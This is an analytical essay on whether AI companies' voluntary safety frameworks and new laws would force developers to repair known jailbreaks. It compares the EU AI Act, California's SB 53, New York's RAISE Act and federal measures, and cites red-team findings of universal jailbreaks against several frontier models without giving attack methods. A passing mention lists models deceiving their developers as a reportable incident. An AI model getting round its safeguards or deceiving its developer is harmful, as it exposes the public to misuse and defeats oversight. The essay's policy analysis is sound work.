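*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that the old policy had clearly presented itself as unconditional, and that making the commitment conditional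 was a massive change. Both are partly right. The exception was in the text, but when people quote a commitment for two years without its exception, in practice they come to rely on the unconditional version.

A company that stopped development for six months could lose its place among the leaders. Repairing a classifier would rarely set it back that far, and Anthropic trained a new one for Fable 5 in under three weeks. The race argument therefore explains why Anthropic no longer promises to pause, but not why it couldn't keep a firm promise to repair serious jailbreaks promptly.

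Anthropic may still be getting better at finding jailbreaks, regardless of what it promises. Its roadmap set a goal of building an internal system that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. The company compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties it had run between April and September. A goal with a date and a test is easier to check than a promise of adequate protection, but Anthropic designed and graded this comparison itself.

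### What happens if a competitor moves first

The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind warns more generally that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

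Meta's 2025 framework does not need a separate clause about rivals' models, because its test is whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Once a rival's model makes the same outcome possible, Meta's model no longer meets that test. The baseline for the jailbreak severity scales shifts in the same way.

Anthropic's current policy makes some of its commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it does. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong safety case itself or no longer believes it has a significant lead. These commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A jailbreak that gets help with biological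 weapons from a model below that threshold wouldn't trigger them.

They are also limited in length. Suppose Anthropic has a lead of $L$ months and would need $T$ months to make its model safe enough. The commitment to delay lasts only

$$\min(T, L).$$

If the work takes six months and Anthropic has a two-month lead, it may continue after two months with four months of work unfinished. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so this example is realistic.

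Anthropic added a useful check on releases that it justifies largely by comparing its own risk with other developers'. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the Risk Report for such a release alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, must also agree. Anthropic can still lower its standards, but it must publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and how that affected the decision.

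### How well companies keep their promises

The best evidence about a single framework comes from a company that reviewed itself. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of the full letter of its policy in several ways during the first year:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It changed the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required.
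- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best, so they may have underestimated what the model could do.
- It hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the safety buffer the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking. It then doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six, for the sensible reason that rushing makes tests worse. Still, a company missing a requirement and then changing it is a pattern to watch for in voluntary frameworks.

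OpenAI's framework affected how it developed GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. At the Critical level, the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened them. The framework was probably not the only reason for the delay, because OpenAI had been criticized over the Hugging Face break-in only weeks earlier.

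For a comparison across the industry, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies against the eight commitments that date from 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged about

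$$\frac{16 \times 17}{5} \approx 54\%.$$

A zero means that a company had disclosed nothing that earned a point. The company may still have excellent security and keep the details private, which is partly desirable. A company could also score highly by publishing a thorough description of safeguards that don't work. The study therefore measures whether outsiders can tell that companies kept their promises, and on average they could for about half of the rubric.

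The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index found that the updated frameworks of five companies had "weak teeth". For the index, outside experts grade companies on governance, safety practices and published policies. It covers more than the White House study, and the reviewers can penalise a framework that promises little. But a policy's grade doesn't measure how much misuse the policy prevents. FAR.AI's attacks and AISI's red-teaming come closer to measuring that, although they cover only a few companies and a few kinds of harm.

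Anthropic now commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that Anthropic had published every report on time without assessing whether the safeguards worked. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports but agreed that the risk was low. The company's policy requires a full external review when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report, which may be private.

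Companies also sometimes do more than they promised. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in general releases. OpenAI likewise held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. Anthropic's policy did not require its delay, so the delay is good evidence of the company's intentions in November 2026, but it is little help in predicting what the company will do when a delay is more expensive.

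### What the EU and the states can enforce

The EU AI Act is the most demanding of the new laws. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, including against adversarial attacks. They must also reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can ask for information, run its own evaluations, require a developer to improve its safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

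The Act is general, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaks, and they may keep a model on the market only if they judge its serious risks acceptable.

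Under METR's example framework, which draws on the Code, the developer reassesses its most capable model at least every six months, gives independent evaluators access to versions of the model with few safeguards, and updates its report to the authorities when something materially changes the risk. A new universal jailbreak could easily count as such a change. The developer still decides first whether the risk is acceptable, but the Commission can disagree.

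California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead lets developers write their own safety frameworks and then requires them to follow what they wrote. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each must publish its framework and explain any material change within 30 days. A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

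Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals or tampers with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause such harm.

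A prosecutor enforcing California's SB 53 against Anthropic would probably start from a separate compliance framework, not the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls that policy voluntary and says it handles legal requirements separately to keep the policy focused on the gravest risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for being the first company to write a separate compliance document, which he considers weaker, and said it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. thezvi reproduces his complaints and part of Amodei's reply, which cites Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its very strict biology filters among the things the company did to its own disadvantage.

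New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and follows California's law more closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has an audit law that emphasizes checks by someone other than the developer.

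For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times California's limit of $1 million for a single violation. As an invented example, suppose that delaying a release for a week to fix a jailbreak would lose the company $30 million in sales. Even the certainty of California's maximum fine wouldn't make the delay worthwhile, but a 10% chance of the EU's maximum would, because it amounts to an expected fine of $60 million. A California case could still hurt the company more than the fine alone, because it would put a broken promise on the public record, where customers and other plaintiffs could use it.

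These state laws might not survive, because a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would override significant parts of state AI law. Calvin thinks the bill would also require the government to meet an enormously high standard before it could block a dangerous model. thezvi judges that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have displaced.

### The June order and the September accord

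The federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a body to review advanced models before release, and companies could supposedly choose whether to take part. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

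Under the order, government reviewers would examine a model before its public release, whereas under the accord each company oversees itself and hires the auditor. For a known jailbreak, the order looks more useful in theory, because officials could compare the developer's account with their own tests before release, while an auditor may only check that the company has and follows a procedure for handling jailbreaks.

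The order was also less voluntary than it sounded, because officials held it against Anthropic that Fable 5 had skipped the review. After the Fable 5 shutdown, companies may treat the next voluntary request as an instruction. That gives the government influence over releases without a published standard that companies can comply with or appeal against.

### Whether any rule would have changed what the developer did

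In most of the cases so far, the developer knew about a jailbreak before anyone used it to cause serious harm. This section explains how each rule would apply to a developer in that position.

| Rule | Would it have changed the response to a known jailbreak? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 2.2 | Yes, if the jailbreak gave real help with a catastrophe and Anthropic was slow to repair it |
| The five companies' present frameworks | Rarely, because the developer decides what is sufficient |
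| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possibly, because the Commission can require better safeguards or restrict the model |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework promised a particular response |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably as in California, from 2027 |
| Illinois' audit law | Indirectly, if an auditor noticed that the developer had ignored its own procedure |
| June 2 executive order | Perhaps before release, if the developer agreed to a review |
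| White House accord | Probably not |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks for it. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to follow its own framework, but that framework let its leaders decide that the remaining risk was low enough. The law's ban on misleading statements would have mattered if OpenAI had claimed that AISI could no longer break the system, but OpenAI disclosed the result in its system card. Under the EU's rules, the Commission could have asked how a system that experts broke within hours was robust enough, but its enforcement powers began 24 days after the public release.

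Anthropic repaired the Amazon bypass because the government had taken Fable 5 offline under export-control law. None of the AI-specific rules would have required the repair, since the finding was narrow, hadn't hurt anyone, and concerned hacking, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold.

The rules look weakest in xAI's case. SB 53 had not yet taken effect when Rich Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak and got only an automated reply. If he sent the same email today, California could act only if xAI had promised in its framework to respond to such reports, or had misled people about the risk. The EU has stronger grounds to act, because xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. The hundreds of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 would give the Commission a strong reason to question xAI. The case would be a good first test of the EU's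 powers, because the same attacks failed completely against two other companies' models and xAI could hardly argue that better protection was impossible.

The EU can order a developer to stop distributing a model's weights, but nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. These rules also barely cover the weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations, where product-liability law has been more relevant than any AI safety statute.

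Under Amodei's proposed legislation, according to Mathur, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a release or even internal use if it found the risk unacceptable. Such a regulator could have delayed GPT-5.6 until AISI needed days rather than hours to jailbreak it. It could also have approved the release for the same reasons OpenAI gave. The proposal would give the decision to a body without a commercial interest in it, but someone would still have to decide how hard a model should be to jailbreak.

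### Whether binding rules discourage candour

Developers now publish a good deal that no law requires. OpenAI didn't have to report that AISI found jailbreaks in every round, and Anthropic didn't have to list the ways it had fallen short of its own policy. If regulators punished companies for weaknesses they admit to, the companies might stop admitting them, and outsiders would know less than they do under the voluntary system.

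A developer with a secret weakness will disclose it, if it thinks only about money, when hiding it is more expensive. Let $D$ be the cost of disclosure, $q$ the chance that a hidden weakness comes out anyway, and $S$ the extra penalty for having hidden it. Disclosure is cheaper when

$$D < qS.$$

Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and hidden weaknesses come out one time in five (both figures are invented). The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $50 million to make disclosure the less expensive choice. A fine of $1 million is far too small, so under these assumptions the developer stays quiet. A regulator can strengthen the incentive to disclose by raising the penalty, making discovery more likely through outside testing, or reducing what companies lose when they disclose. Adding a fine for the weakness itself weakens that incentive,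 because it makes disclosure more expensive.

SB 53 penalizes companies for broken promises and misleading statements, but not for admitting that a safeguard can fail. California also exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so a company can report an incident to the state without revealing it to competitors or potential plaintiffs.

The law seems more likely to discourage companies from making commitments than from disclosing gaps, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to put less in it. The timing is consistent with this, since within six months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause and xAI had dropped its numerical limit on dangerous answers. Neither company gave the law as its reason, and Anthropic's explanation about competitors is believable without it. But the law enforces only what companies promise,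 so it will gradually have less to enforce if vague promises are the safest ones to make.

The EU's Act sets duties that a company can't remove by rewriting its own policy. But if a developer has to act on every serious jailbreak it knows about, it can reduce its obligations by searching less thoroughly. Mandatory adversarial testing is the obvious remedy, though a developer can meet that requirement with mediocre testers. Independent testing solves more of the problem, because the developer can't prevent a finding by not looking for it, and a company that has already disclosed a weakness loses little when someone else finds it.
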